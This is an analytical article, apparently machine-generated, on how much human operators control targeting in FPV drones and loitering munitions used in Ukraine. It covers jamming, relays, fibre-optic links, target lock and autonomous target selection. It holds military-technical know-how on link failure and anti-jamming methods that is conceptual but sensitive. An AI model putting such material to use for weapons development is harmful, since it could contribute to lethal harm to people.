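# Human control over targeting in FPV drones and loitering munitions

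## FPV drones, loitering munitions and the steps of an attack

FPV drones and loitering munitions are small flying weapons that carry an explosive into a target and destroy themselves. Russia and Ukraine both launch them in very large numbers. A person usually controls the weapon from a distance over a link that carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator. Jamming, the transmission of radio noise to drown out signals, often cuts the link before the drone arrives, and manufacturers have responded with software that can finish part of the attack without the operator. This raises the question of who decided what the drone hits when the link fails a few seconds before impact and the drone flies on.

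The operator or the software may have chosen the target. In a looser sense, a commander who sent the drone off half an hour earlier may have chosen it. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the weapons and of what "an attack" consists of.

### The two weapons

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera, and steers as if on board. Most FPV drones are quadcopters, small four-rotor machines descended from hobbyists' racing drones. The same airframe can do several jobs, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. It becomes a one-way attack drone with an explosive charge, a bomber with a release mechanism, or a scout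 with other sensors. "FPV drone" here means the one-way attack version.

A loitering munition is a single-use weapon that can wait over an area until a target appears, then dive into it. Most have wings and come from established arms manufacturers. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, circles until it detects an enemy radar's emissions and can attack the radar without human intervention. The later Harop carries a camera that an operator uses to find a target, as do the smaller Russian Lancet and American Switchblade, both used in Ukraine. The operator of such a weapon can usually call off the attack in mid-flight, which nobody can do with an artillery shell.

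The two classes originally differed in how long they could wait for a target. A loitering munition can stay in the air long enough to search for one itself, while a quadcopter drains its battery quickly and tends to fly towards something that another drone has already found. That difference is shrinking. Oleksandra Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, calls FPV drones "miniature loitering munitions". She also reports that winged FPV drones, which pilots fly in the same way but which carry a much larger charge, are spreading, and that Russian forces use one winged drone, the Molniya, to carry a smaller quadcopter towards the target. Some FPV drones that are connected to the pilot by glass fibre instead of radio can wait on the ground beside a road.

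Different types of weapon also share the same software. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms sell it in compact modules that fit small FPV drones, long-range attack drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. The type of drone therefore does not reliably indicate who controls the targeting.

### One truck

Suppose a Ukrainian crew is hunting supply trucks on a road behind the Russian front, and people carry out every step. The attack begins when someone *sends the drone to an area*. A commander assigns a stretch of the road, and the pilot launches the drone. This already narrows the possible targets considerably, because the drone has a range of only a few kilometres.

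The next step is to *search* for anything that might be a target. The pilot can do this through the goggles, though others may have done it beforehand. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, said in an interview covered by UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that commanders can follow enemy movements on screens at their command posts, using both reconnaissance and FPV drones.

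To *identify* something moving under the trees, the pilot has to decide both what it is (a truck) and whose it is (the Russian army's rather than a farmer's). A camera image helps more with the first judgement than with the second, which may depend on markings, the load, or the crew's knowledge that civilians left the district months ago.

There are two trucks, and the pilot picks the one at the rear. This is *choosing the target*, which means settling on one particular object rather than a class of objects. *Approving the attack* means deciding to go ahead against that object at that time and place, with whatever is next to it. These are separate decisions, though they are easy to treat as one when the same person in an FPV crew makes both within a second. A pilot can pick out the rear truck and ask for permission to attack, and a commander who has seen people in the house beside the road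 can refuse.

The pilot then *steers to impact*, correcting for the truck's speed until the video cuts out. The remaining item, to *abort*, is listed last, but the pilot can do it at any time from launch until the last instant, as long as the link holds. If the canvas lifts and the truck is full of villagers, the pilot can still turn the drone away.

If jamming cuts the link four seconds before impact, the pilot can no longer steer the drone. It will probably come down somewhere near the road, perhaps in a field, instead of hitting the target the pilot chose.

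### Four ways to divide the work

The flight just described is *manual control*: a person performs every step, and a broken link generally ends the attack.

Under *target lock*, the pilot still finds, identifies and chooses the rear truck, but then marks it on the video, and the software steers the drone from there. Software steering over the last part of the flight is called terminal guidance, and target lock is terminal guidance towards an object that the operator has marked. CSIS classes this function as "autonomous navigation", a label that can overstate what it does. If the link fails after the pilot has marked the truck, the drone flies on, and the answer to the opening question is still the pilot, provided that the software keeps tracking the right truck. But the pilot can no longer abort, so nobody can stop the attack if an ambulance pulls alongside in those four seconds.

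In the arrangement where *software proposes and the operator approves*, the software also does part of the searching. Automatic target recognition finds objects in the camera image and sorts them into classes such as truck or person. It points out the rear truck, and the operator accepts or rejects the suggestion. *Game of drones* (October 2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reported that Ukrainian forces had begun initial tests of drones able to detect and attack vehicles autonomously, while a human operator at a command post still made the decision to strike. OSW thought it "only a matter of time" before that changed.

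With *autonomous target selection*, the software chooses which object the drone attacks. People still choose the road and the time, and they set the target profile, which describes the objects the software should treat as targets. If the profile amounts to "truck", people have decided that the drone should hit a truck on this road, but nobody has chosen the rear truck or looked at it before the attack. Of the four arrangements, only this one allows an attack to succeed if the link fails before anyone has seen the truck.

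| Step | Manual control | Target lock | Software proposes, operator approves | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to an area | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Search | Person | Person | Software, often with a person | Software |
| Identify | Person | Person | Software sorts, person checks | Software, from the target profile |
| Choose the target | Person | Person, by marking it | Software suggests, person settles | Software |
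| Approve the attack | Person | Person | Person | No person for the particular target |
| Steer to impact | Person | Software | Usually software | Software |
| Abort | Person, while the link holds | Person, while the link holds | Person, while the link holds | Person, if one is watching over a working link |

A single drone can move between these columns during a flight, as when a pilot flies by hand for ten minutes and then switches on target lock for the final approach. The columns are also hard to tell apart by watching a strike. If a drone loses its link and still hits a moving truck, an onlooker at the roadside can't tell whether a pilot marked the truck beforehand or the software picked it, because the onlooker didn't see what happened earlier on the screen.

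### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military technology usually describe these differences with the metaphor of a loop. A human is *in the loop* if a person must choose or approve each target before the attack goes ahead. A human is *on the loop* if the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the system proceeds by itself and no person is in a position to stop it.

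A person can have a different role in each step of an attack. With target lock, the pilot is in the loop when choosing a truck to attack, on the loop while the software steers and the pilot can still intervene, and out of the loop if the link fails. All three terms can apply to the same attack within perhaps ten seconds, so a manufacturer that advertises a "human in the loop" may be referring to any of these moments. With autonomous target selection, a supervisor who can veto the drone's choice is on the loop only while the link works, and the jamming that makes such software attractive also cuts that link.

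Even careful writers sometimes confuse control "in the loop" with supervision "on the loop". CSIS writes that humans still make the engagement decisions in Ukraine, which is the ordinary sense of "in the loop": no attack happens until a person approves it. But it also describes the human-in-the-loop role as letting operators override an autonomous system when necessary. Under the usual definitions, that is supervision *on* the loop, because the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time.

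The word "autonomous" is also unreliable. CSIS found that Ukraine has no formal definition of it in law or policy, and that Ukrainian sources often apply it to any unmanned machine, or to one with basic functions such as navigation. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, though people operated the machines by remote control throughout. The legal definitions of an autonomous weapon are mostly based on whether it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, so they concern only some rows of the table. The useful questions about any drone are therefore which steps a person performs and whether that person can still perform them after the link is lost.

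### The scale of use

Published figures on drones in Ukraine mix production capacity, deliveries to the army and targets hit, and they seldom distinguish FPV drones from other types, so each figure has to be interpreted separately.

OSW estimated that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024 and expected it to make more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over 2 million FPV drones. Molloy gives 4.5 million as the 2025 figure for FPV drones alone. OSW's breakdown is probably safer to use, because Molloy's passage also describes growth from about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 as a 900 per cent increase, when by her own figures it was 900-fold. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and had a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

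It is less certain how many of those 10 million are FPV drones. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council claims that more than 160 companies have the capacity to make more than 8 million a year in 2026, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi*, though actual output may be lower. Firsov, the serviceman, expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, but he adds that Ukraine makes bomber and interceptor drones in still greater numbers, which would exceed Zelensky's total. Procurement figures are more certain. By October 2026 the Defence Ministry's contracts for FPV drones already exceeded those of all 2025 by 54 per cent, UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reported.

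The figures for Russian drone production and use come from interested parties on both sides. Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister who oversees the arms industry, claimed in Kommersant's *Мантуров* that Russian firms could deliver more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year. In November 2026, the European Union's defence commissioner cited Ukrainian forecasts that Russia would use around 10 million drones of all kinds that year, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*.

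The Ukrainian armed forces consumed an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) reproduces the Defence Ministry's monthly counts of targets hit, which rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, or roughly one every ten seconds. The total for the year had passed 2 million by 17 November, compared with nearly 820,000 in all of 2025, according to the office of the President of Ukraine. The hit counts cover every type of drone, and Ukrainian officials verify them. Units also earn points for recorded hits, which they can exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to overstate their hits.

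A count of hits understates the number of attempts. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate military branch for drones, flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026 and hit 188,145 targets, according to their commander in UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is about 2.3 missions per target. The number of drones used up per target can differ, because a bomber drone can return and fly again, unlike an FPV drone that reaches its target.

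## How jamming cuts the operator off, and ways to stay connected

An FPV drone's radio link uses two separate signals, one for commands and one for video. Many drones also use a third signal, from navigation satellites, to calculate their position. A jammer can block any one of these and leave the others, and what the pilot can still do depends on which one is blocked.

### Commands, video and satellite navigation

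If jamming blocks the command link, the pilot can't steer, mark a target or abort. The video may still arrive, so the pilot might see villagers climbing out of a targeted truck and be unable to turn the drone away. If jamming blocks the video link instead, the pilot can still steer but can't search, identify anything or see what has moved next to the target. The pilot could still turn the drone away, but would have to decide from the last frames received.

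According to GSMinfo's *Дрони на оптоволокні* (2026), a jammer that covers only some frequencies may cut the picture, the controls or both. The jammer's position also matters because jamming acts on receivers. The drone receives commands and the pilot receives video, so a jammer beside the target is close to the command receiver but kilometres from the video receiver.

*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on drones, classifies jamming as an attack on the connection between the drone and its command centre. It classifies spoofing, the transmission of false satellite navigation signals, as an attack on how the drone itself functions. A spoofed signal can make a drone register a much higher altitude than its real one and so cause it to destroy itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's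 *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

An FPV pilot with clear video can do without satellite navigation by following roads and tree lines. Losing satellite navigation matters more to a weapon that flies a long programmed route, because it may arrive over the wrong district. Any later choice of target is then made in an area where people did not mean to send the weapon. Some drones stay on route without satellite navigation by comparing their camera images with stored satellite maps, but this does not reconnect them with the operator.

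### Why the link fails near the target

The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. At twice the distance a receiver gets a quarter of the power, and at ten times the distance a hundredth. The drone receives the operator's commands and the jammer's noise at the same time, so what counts is how the two compare. If both transmitters are equally powerful and the ground is open, then

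jammer's strength ÷ operator's strength = (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)².

Suppose the truck is 5.5 km from the pilot and has a jammer on its roof. The drone flies straight from the pilot to the truck.

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Jammer's strength relative to operator's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4.5 km | about 1/20 |
| 2.75 km | 2.75 km | equal |
| 5 km | 500 m | 100 times |
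| 5.4 km | 100 m | about 2,900 times |

For the first half of the flight, the operator's signal is stronger than the jammer's. By the time the drone is 500 m from the truck, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the operator's, and at 100 m it is nearly 3,000 times as strong. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 m in 18 seconds. Armies put jammers on and around drones' targets, so the link is weakest when the pilot most needs it to pick the truck, look at what is beside it and steer.

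Jammers and pilots' radios seldom transmit at equal power. A jammer on a vehicle can be much more powerful than a pilot's radio, though an antenna that concentrates the pilot's signal in one direction narrows the gap. Radios also differ in how much noise they tolerate. These factors change how close the drone gets to the target before the link fails, but jamming still grows stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone approaches, because the distance to the jammer shrinks towards zero while the distance to the pilot barely changes.

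Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider in an interview relayed by UNIAN that crews often lose the signal before the drone hits. He blamed Russian jamming and the way many drones are built.

### Losing the link without a jammer

Radio at common drone frequencies works best when the two antennas have a clear line between them, and a drone loses that line when it descends to attack. The curve of the earth sets an outer limit, called the radio horizon. Over smooth ground, an antenna's horizon distance in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of its height in metres, and the limit for two antennas is the sum of their horizon distances. With the pilot's antenna on a 4 m mast and the drone at 100 m, the limit is almost 50 km. If the target is 20 km away, the drone drops below the horizon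 at a height of about 8 m.

At FPV distances, trees and hills matter more than the earth's curve. If a truck is parked 5 km from the pilot and 200 m behind a row of trees 15 m tall, a drone attacking it loses its clear line to the pilot's mast at roughly 15 m above the ground, before the hardest part of the steering. The trees usually weaken the signal before they cut it, since some radio energy bends over them or passes through the leaves. But they don't shield the drone from a jammer on the truck, so the operator's signal drops while the jammer's keeps rising as the drone closes in.

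Satellite links can fail even without jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through an onboard terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Zhluktenko said that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes break the connection because the antenna no longer points at the satellite. A steep dive is a normal way to end an attack, so the operator can lose contact with this kind of drone in the last seconds.

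### Frequencies, relays and satellites

A pilot can stay connected by moving the link to a frequency that the jammer doesn't cover. IEEE Spectrum describes a radio that lets operators switch among six frequency bands to keep both control and video. Other radios use frequency hopping, changing frequency many times a second in a sequence known to both ends. A jammer can cover a wider band, but this leaves less power for each part of the band. If it has to cover a hundred times as much of the spectrum, it loses its hundredfold advantage at 500 m, but at 100 m its signal would still be about 29 times as strong as the operator's. Changing frequencies therefore keeps the pilot connected for longer, but a jammer close to the target can still cut the link at the end of the flight.

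Relay drones shorten the distance between the attacking drone and the transmitter controlling it. The relay waits behind the attacking drone and passes signals between it and the pilot, flying high enough to keep a clear line of sight over hills and trees. If the relay stays 1 km from the attacking drone and transmits as powerfully as the pilot would, the signal from a jammer 500 m from the attacking drone is only 4 times as strong as the control signal, instead of 100 times. The jammer regains its hundredfold advantage when the attacking drone is 100 m away from it. The crew also needs another aircraft, which requires its own link and which the enemy can shoot down.

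With a satellite link, a pilot can fly the drone from any distance. "You could even fly it from a café in Kyiv," a speaker says in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. The terminal also points upwards, away from most jammers on the ground. A terminal costs about $300, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. Satellite control can keep a person in charge over very long distances, but it is least dependable when the drone dives at its target.

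### Fibre-optic cable

The most widely adopted alternative replaces the radio link between the pilot and the drone with a glass fibre thinner than fishing line. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone during flight and stays where it falls, so the drone doesn't drag the whole length behind it. Equipment at each end converts electrical signals into pulses of light and back, and the fibre carries commands to the drone and video to the pilot. Power still comes from the drone's own battery.

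Optical fiber carries the signal as light, so radio jamming doesn't break the link. The radio horizon doesn't break it either, so a pilot can fly down behind a tree line or into a building and keep a clear picture until impact. The drone also emits no radio signal that would reveal its approach. Fiber considerably improves human control because the pilot can identify the target, switch to another or abort right up to impact, which no radio method can reliably allow near a jammer.

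Russian forces first used fibre-optic drones in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. The Ukrainian troops there depended on a single supply road from Sumy, and the drones could reach any vehicle on it despite jamming. By mid-2025 Ukraine was catching up, and it has since approved more than 80 fibre-optic models of its own.

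*Range.* In January 2026, these drones worked at 15 to 25 km in most Ukrainian units, and some teams went much further, crews told Ukrainska Pravda for *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). An expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) puts the longest recorded cables at 50 km. A Russian soldier who winds the spools gives the same figure in Zvezda's *Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз* (2026), and recalls that 10 km was an achievement when he started. But turns and detours use up fibre, so a 20 km spool doesn't guarantee a strike 20 km away, according to GSMinfo.

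*Weight.* GSMinfo lists one 15 km spool of fibre at 1.4 kg, which a small quadcopter has to carry along with its battery and explosive. At the same weight per kilometre, 40 km of fibre would weigh about 3.7 kg. Thinner fibre and lighter spools reduce the weight, but longer fibre still leaves less capacity for the payload. Russia has put 40 km spools on the Molniya, its cheap winged drone, and these versions can carry only fairly light loads, according to HuffPost's *Los expertos militares ucranianos coinciden*.

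The price of good optical fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, UA.News reports, as drone makers and builders of data centres compete for it. The founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries said that the fibre for a single 30 km drone can cost nearly $1,000. In a May post quoted in 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* (2026), Zhluktenko wrote that a 50 km spool had gone from $300 to "easily $2500". That is $50 a kilometre, more than UA.News's figure, perhaps because he was pricing a finished spool instead of bare fibre. At these prices a Starlink terminal is cheaper for long flights, and UA.News says some manufacturers have turned to it.

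A fibre-optic drone's cable can catch on branches or rubble, lose signal where it bends too sharply, or snap, which ends the connection completely. Ilya Filimonov, head of research at the Ukrainian maker 3DTech, acknowledges in RBC-Ukraine's *Пять БПЛА на оптоволокне с одного пульта* (2026) that sharp manoeuvres and vehicles can damage the fibre, and that several drones launched together can tangle. Crews complained to Ukrainska Pravda of fibre that doesn't unwind properly in flight, and one officer recalled early drones that "crashed for no obvious reason".

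It is hard to say how often the fibre breaks. Censor.NET's *НАUДI заявила про критичні ризики під час закупівлі оптоволоконних FPV-дронів* (2026) reports a claim by NAUDI, Ukraine's defence industry association, that poor fibre breaks in more than 50 per cent of cases on some models already in service. NAUDI was arguing for stricter quality rules in a very large state purchase, and its members sell drones, so it had reason to pick the worst models. LB.ua's *Військовим вперше закуплять FPV-дрони на оптоволокні за характеристиками Міноборони* (2026) reports that the purchase was the first for which the Defence Ministry had set specifications for fibre-optic FPV drones. NAUDI objected that the specifications didn't include the fibre's thickness or the load it should withstand before breaking.

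Fibre doesn't guarantee that the pilot stays in control, but it changes where control is likely to fail. Jamming disrupts the radio link mostly near the target, whereas a fibre can snap at the first tree line, before the drone reaches the road.

Crews can also combine the methods. 3DTech makes a ground station that connects up to five fibre-optic drones to one console. In September 2026 it was preparing a combat test in which the operator would control the station through Starlink. The satellite terminal would stay on the ground, so a drone's dive would not disturb it.

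### How widely each side uses fibre

Estimates of the share of drones in use that are controlled by fibre-optic cable range from 15 to 70 per cent, mostly because they measure different things.

The firmest figures for Ukraine are for deliveries under state contracts, which GSMinfo puts at 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025. That is a little under 19 per cent of the just over 2 million FPV drones that OSW forecast for the year, or about 8 per cent of Molloy's 4.5 million. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because units also buy drones themselves and receive them from volunteers. An officer at a Ukrainian military centre told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front, which is roughly consistent with these figures.

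Deliveries then accelerated. In less than four months of 2026 the army received 92 per cent of the previous year's total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total*. That is about 344,000 drones, or more than a million a year at that pace. Yet in the same May post Zhluktenko wrote that soldiers were using fibre less than before because of its price. Both could be true if the state bought more drones while units paying for their own bought fewer.

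The 70 per cent figure comes from *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) and applies only to Ukraine's National Guard, where the share had been about a fifth. Units differ widely in what they can afford. An officer of the Guard's Khartiia unit told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply covered up to a third of its need for fibre-optic drones, and that the rest came through online military marketplaces, the unit's budget or soldiers' own money. A well-supplied force can therefore have a much higher share than the average for the front.

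Figures for Russia are less reliable because most come from Ukrainian sources. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of Russian FPV drones in 2025 were fibre-optic, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. By January 2026 a Ukrainian pilot had the impression that the Russians had "almost completely switched to fibre optics", but a pilot sees only one stretch of the front. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in the same month that his side was still catching up. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts Ukraine ahead in April, with 32 per cent to Russia's 24 per cent, but it gives no source for these percentages, so they can't establish which side was ahead.

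Russia can get fibre more easily than Ukraine. UA.News reports that Russia buys it centrally and in bulk under direct agreements with Chinese suppliers, while Ukrainian makers depend on hundreds of separate companies and intermediaries. Russia is also extending fibre to larger weapons. In November 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that Russian forces were using more fibre-optic Molniyas with a range of up to 30 km (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

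Fibre-optic drones are now a standard weapon on both sides. But the evidence suggests that they are a minority of the drones used outside well-supplied units such as the National Guard's, so many drones still rely on radio or satellite links that can fail before impact.

### Before or after the pilot has seen the target

The effect of losing the link depends heavily on whether the pilot has already found the target. Suppose the pilot can make out two trucks from 800 m away, and the link fails once the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. With equal transmitters, that happens at 500 m. At 100 km/h, the pilot has about 11 seconds over those 300 m to see the trucks, choose the rear one and mark it. If the jammer is ten times as powerful, the link fails about 1.3 km out, before the pilot can see either truck.

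Once the pilot has marked the rear truck, target lock can guide the drone to it without the link. But if the link breaks before the pilot has seen a truck, the software has nothing to track, however good its tracking is. The drone can then come down or destroy itself. According to UNIAN, the Blaze, a drone interceptor made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, blows itself up if the link breaks, even though its software can home in on a target. If the drone is to attack anyway, the software has to select the target.

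The crew may have picked the rear truck on a reconnaissance drone's video before the FPV drone was anywhere near the road. If the link then fails 1.3 km out, the crew has chosen a target but hasn't marked it on the FPV drone's own video. To carry out that choice, the software would have to find the road and tell the rear truck from the front one. If the drone dives on the front truck, it will hit a target that the crew decided not to attack.

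## Target lock: the operator chooses, the software follows

Target lock needs the link only when the pilot marks the target on the drone's video. Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, said in Pryamyi's *Can UAVs automatically capture targets* that Russia's long-range Shahed drones would need a stable video channel even with automatic homing on board, because the operator indicates what to attack. Some versions of target lock can also recognise classes of object, which affects how reliably the drone carries out the pilot's choice once the link has gone.

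### From the mark to the impact

To attack the rear truck, the pilot flies by hand until the truck appears on the video, then places a marker on it and confirms. The software stores the patch of image under the marker as a pattern of light, dark and edges. In the next frame, a fraction of a second later, it searches near the truck's last position for the area that most resembles the stored patch. If that area has shifted to the left, the drone turns left. The software repeats this with every frame until the drone hits something.

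The software does all of this on board, using images straight from the camera, so the drone steers the same way even if it loses the link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. The Kyiv Independent compares the function to focus tracking in a digital camera, which keeps a moving subject sharp once the photographer has picked it. Bohdan Sas, president of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, called the final lock and guidance "relatively easy" to automate, according to UNIAN.

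Keeping the lock is harder than starting it because the truck's appearance changes. Between 500 m and 125 m it becomes four times as wide in the picture, and it may also turn a corner or drive into shadow. The software therefore has to update its stored patch during the approach, enough that the patch still matches the truck but not so freely that it gradually takes in the road surface or the truck alongside.

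Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, reportedly intercepted by Russian forces, from a Ukrainian FPV drone that used this function. The link drops several times early in the clip. At 56 seconds an on-screen message indicates that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. Six seconds later the drone has locked on, the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies on without further input. The pilot may have been watching the target for longer than those six seconds. The pilot chooses the vehicle, but the system can't aim at a particular weak point on it. Russian software works in much the same way. In footage of a Lancet strike described in Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator frames a rocket launcher, the words "target acquired" appear, and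 the crosshair stays on the launcher until the strike.

A drone that keeps flying after losing its link may be holding its course without having locked onto a target. The War Zone judged that two early Ukrainian clips of "automated" FPV drones might show only an autopilot doing this. A drone holding its course will reach a parked truck if the pilot had already lined it up, but it will probably miss a truck that drives away. Some drones can both lock onto a target and hold a course. The TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module, has a separate cruise mode that keeps a jammed drone on its path until the pilot regains control, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

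### A patch of image or a kind of object

Software that only follows a patch of image can't identify what the patch contains, so the pilot does all the identifying. The software would follow a tractor or a haystack just as it would an army truck. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, describes drones that store the image of a target and follow it even when it moves, but can't tell one target from another on their own.

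Other systems add automatic target recognition, trained on many example images. Recognition can steady a lock, because a truck that drives into shadow no longer matches the stored patch but still looks like a truck. The Kyiv Independent reports that the maker of the TFL-1 has worked on holding the lock in such cases, including when soldiers hide in tree cover. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises a Le Monde report in which an engineer called reliable performance "extremely difficult", above all in recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

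Recognition can also correct the pilot's mark. Mex, a Ukrainian drone pilot, told Reuters that his guidance system has a "memory bank" trained on motorcycles, cars and so on (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). If he sets a point during the approach, 2 to 3 km from a car, the system "will already adjust to it". If the car is alone in an open field, this makes up for an unsteady hand, and the drone still attacks the car he chose. If two cars stand side by side and the mark falls between them, the software determines which one the drone attacks. Mex can see and correct the result only while he still has video and control.

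In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares the camera's picture with examples loaded beforehand and steers towards a match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. A truck full of villagers can match the class "truck" as well as one full of ammunition.

### The TFL-1 module

The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is a small onboard computer that drone makers add to FPV quadcopters. By most accounts, it takes over from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 m. On a newer drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, the pilot can mark a target from up to 1,000 m away, even a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, and the drone can complete the attack even if the link is lost completely, according to DroneXL (2026). These are the makers' claims, and when the module went into mass production on an earlier drone, Defence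 Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that its reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. An employee drove a car along a dirt road while a pilot flew a drone without explosives towards it. The pilot selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car without further input from him.

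The flash shows that the drone has locked onto something, but the pilot still has to check that it is the right object. That was easy with one car on an empty road. With two trucks on the road, the pilot would have only until the jammer cut the video to see which one the drone had locked onto.

It is less clear how much the module relies on recognition. NPR reports that it uses a neural network, software that learns from examples, to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, drawing on hours of combat footage. Velhan lists a green mode for manual tracking, a red one for "AI targeting" and a blue one with an enhanced neural network for armoured vehicles. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* also describes a function that refines the target to improve accuracy at the end of the flight. If this function only moves the aim from a truck's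 bonnet to its cab, the drone still attacks the truck that the pilot chose, but it might attack a different one if the function could move the aim to the next truck.

Stab told NPR that safeguards prevent the drones from going rogue and that humans select the target. Neither NPR nor DroneXL reports whether the pilot can retake control after the lock. That ability matters as much as the initial choice of what to hit if villagers appear beside the target ten seconds later.

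How much the pilot controls also depends on what the company chooses to automate. Azhnyuk told NPR that the same basic image-recognition tools can be used to navigate, fly towards a target or choose one autonomously. Terminal guidance is the first stage on the company's public roadmap and autonomous search and destroy is the third, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

### What the operator can still do after the lock

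The LITAVR shows more clearly what an operator controls once terminal guidance has begun. The Ukrainian company F-Drones builds this interceptor drone mainly to destroy Russian attack drones such as the Shahed in the air, though it can also strike targets on the ground. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* explains that the system highlights a target, usually at up to 2 km. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button labelled Intercept, and the drone flies to it on its own. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely.

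According to *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the pilot controls only the speed in the terminal phase and the system does everything else. If the pilot finds no target, they can make the warhead safe and fly the drone home.

During terminal guidance, the operator can't steer the LITAVR towards a second Shahed that turns out to matter more. They can stop the attack by detonating the interceptor early, or presumably by slowing it down so that the target escapes. When an interceptor is detonated early in the air, the crew usually loses one drone with a 500 g warhead, although fragments fall on whatever is below. Early detonation is a much worse way to abort an attack on a ground target. If villagers climb out of the targeted truck when the drone is 20 m away, an explosion there could still injure them, whereas a pilot who can steer may be able to crash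 the drone in a field.

F-Drones has since automated more of the flight. LB.ua (2026) reports that, according to the company, a newer version needs only the target's coordinates from a radar. The operator presses Start, and the drone takes off, catches up with the target and locks on without a pilot. Several hundred metres from the target, it slows down and keeps following until the operator presses Intercept, the only other action the operator takes.

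The LITAVR's lock comes before the human decision. It only keeps a target in view while the operator decides whether to attack, so it is closer to the arrangement in which software proposes a target and the operator approves it. By contrast, when Professor locked onto the car, he had already chosen it, and marking it started the attack. The word "lock" therefore doesn't show whether anyone has decided to attack. Descriptions of the LITAVR can easily obscure the operator's role. The ministry writes that the system "identifies the target", while El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* says it identifies the *selected* target, which implies that a person selected it first. Litnarovych's *Ukraine's New LITAVR Interceptor Drone Can Lock Onto Targets by Itself* says the drone locks on by itself.

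The percentage of an attack that is automated is also not much help in judging human control. According to UNIAN, the ministry said in June that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor's attack cycle, with the operator choosing the target and giving the command to attack. Those two decisions matter most for human control, and they fall within the remaining 5 per cent.

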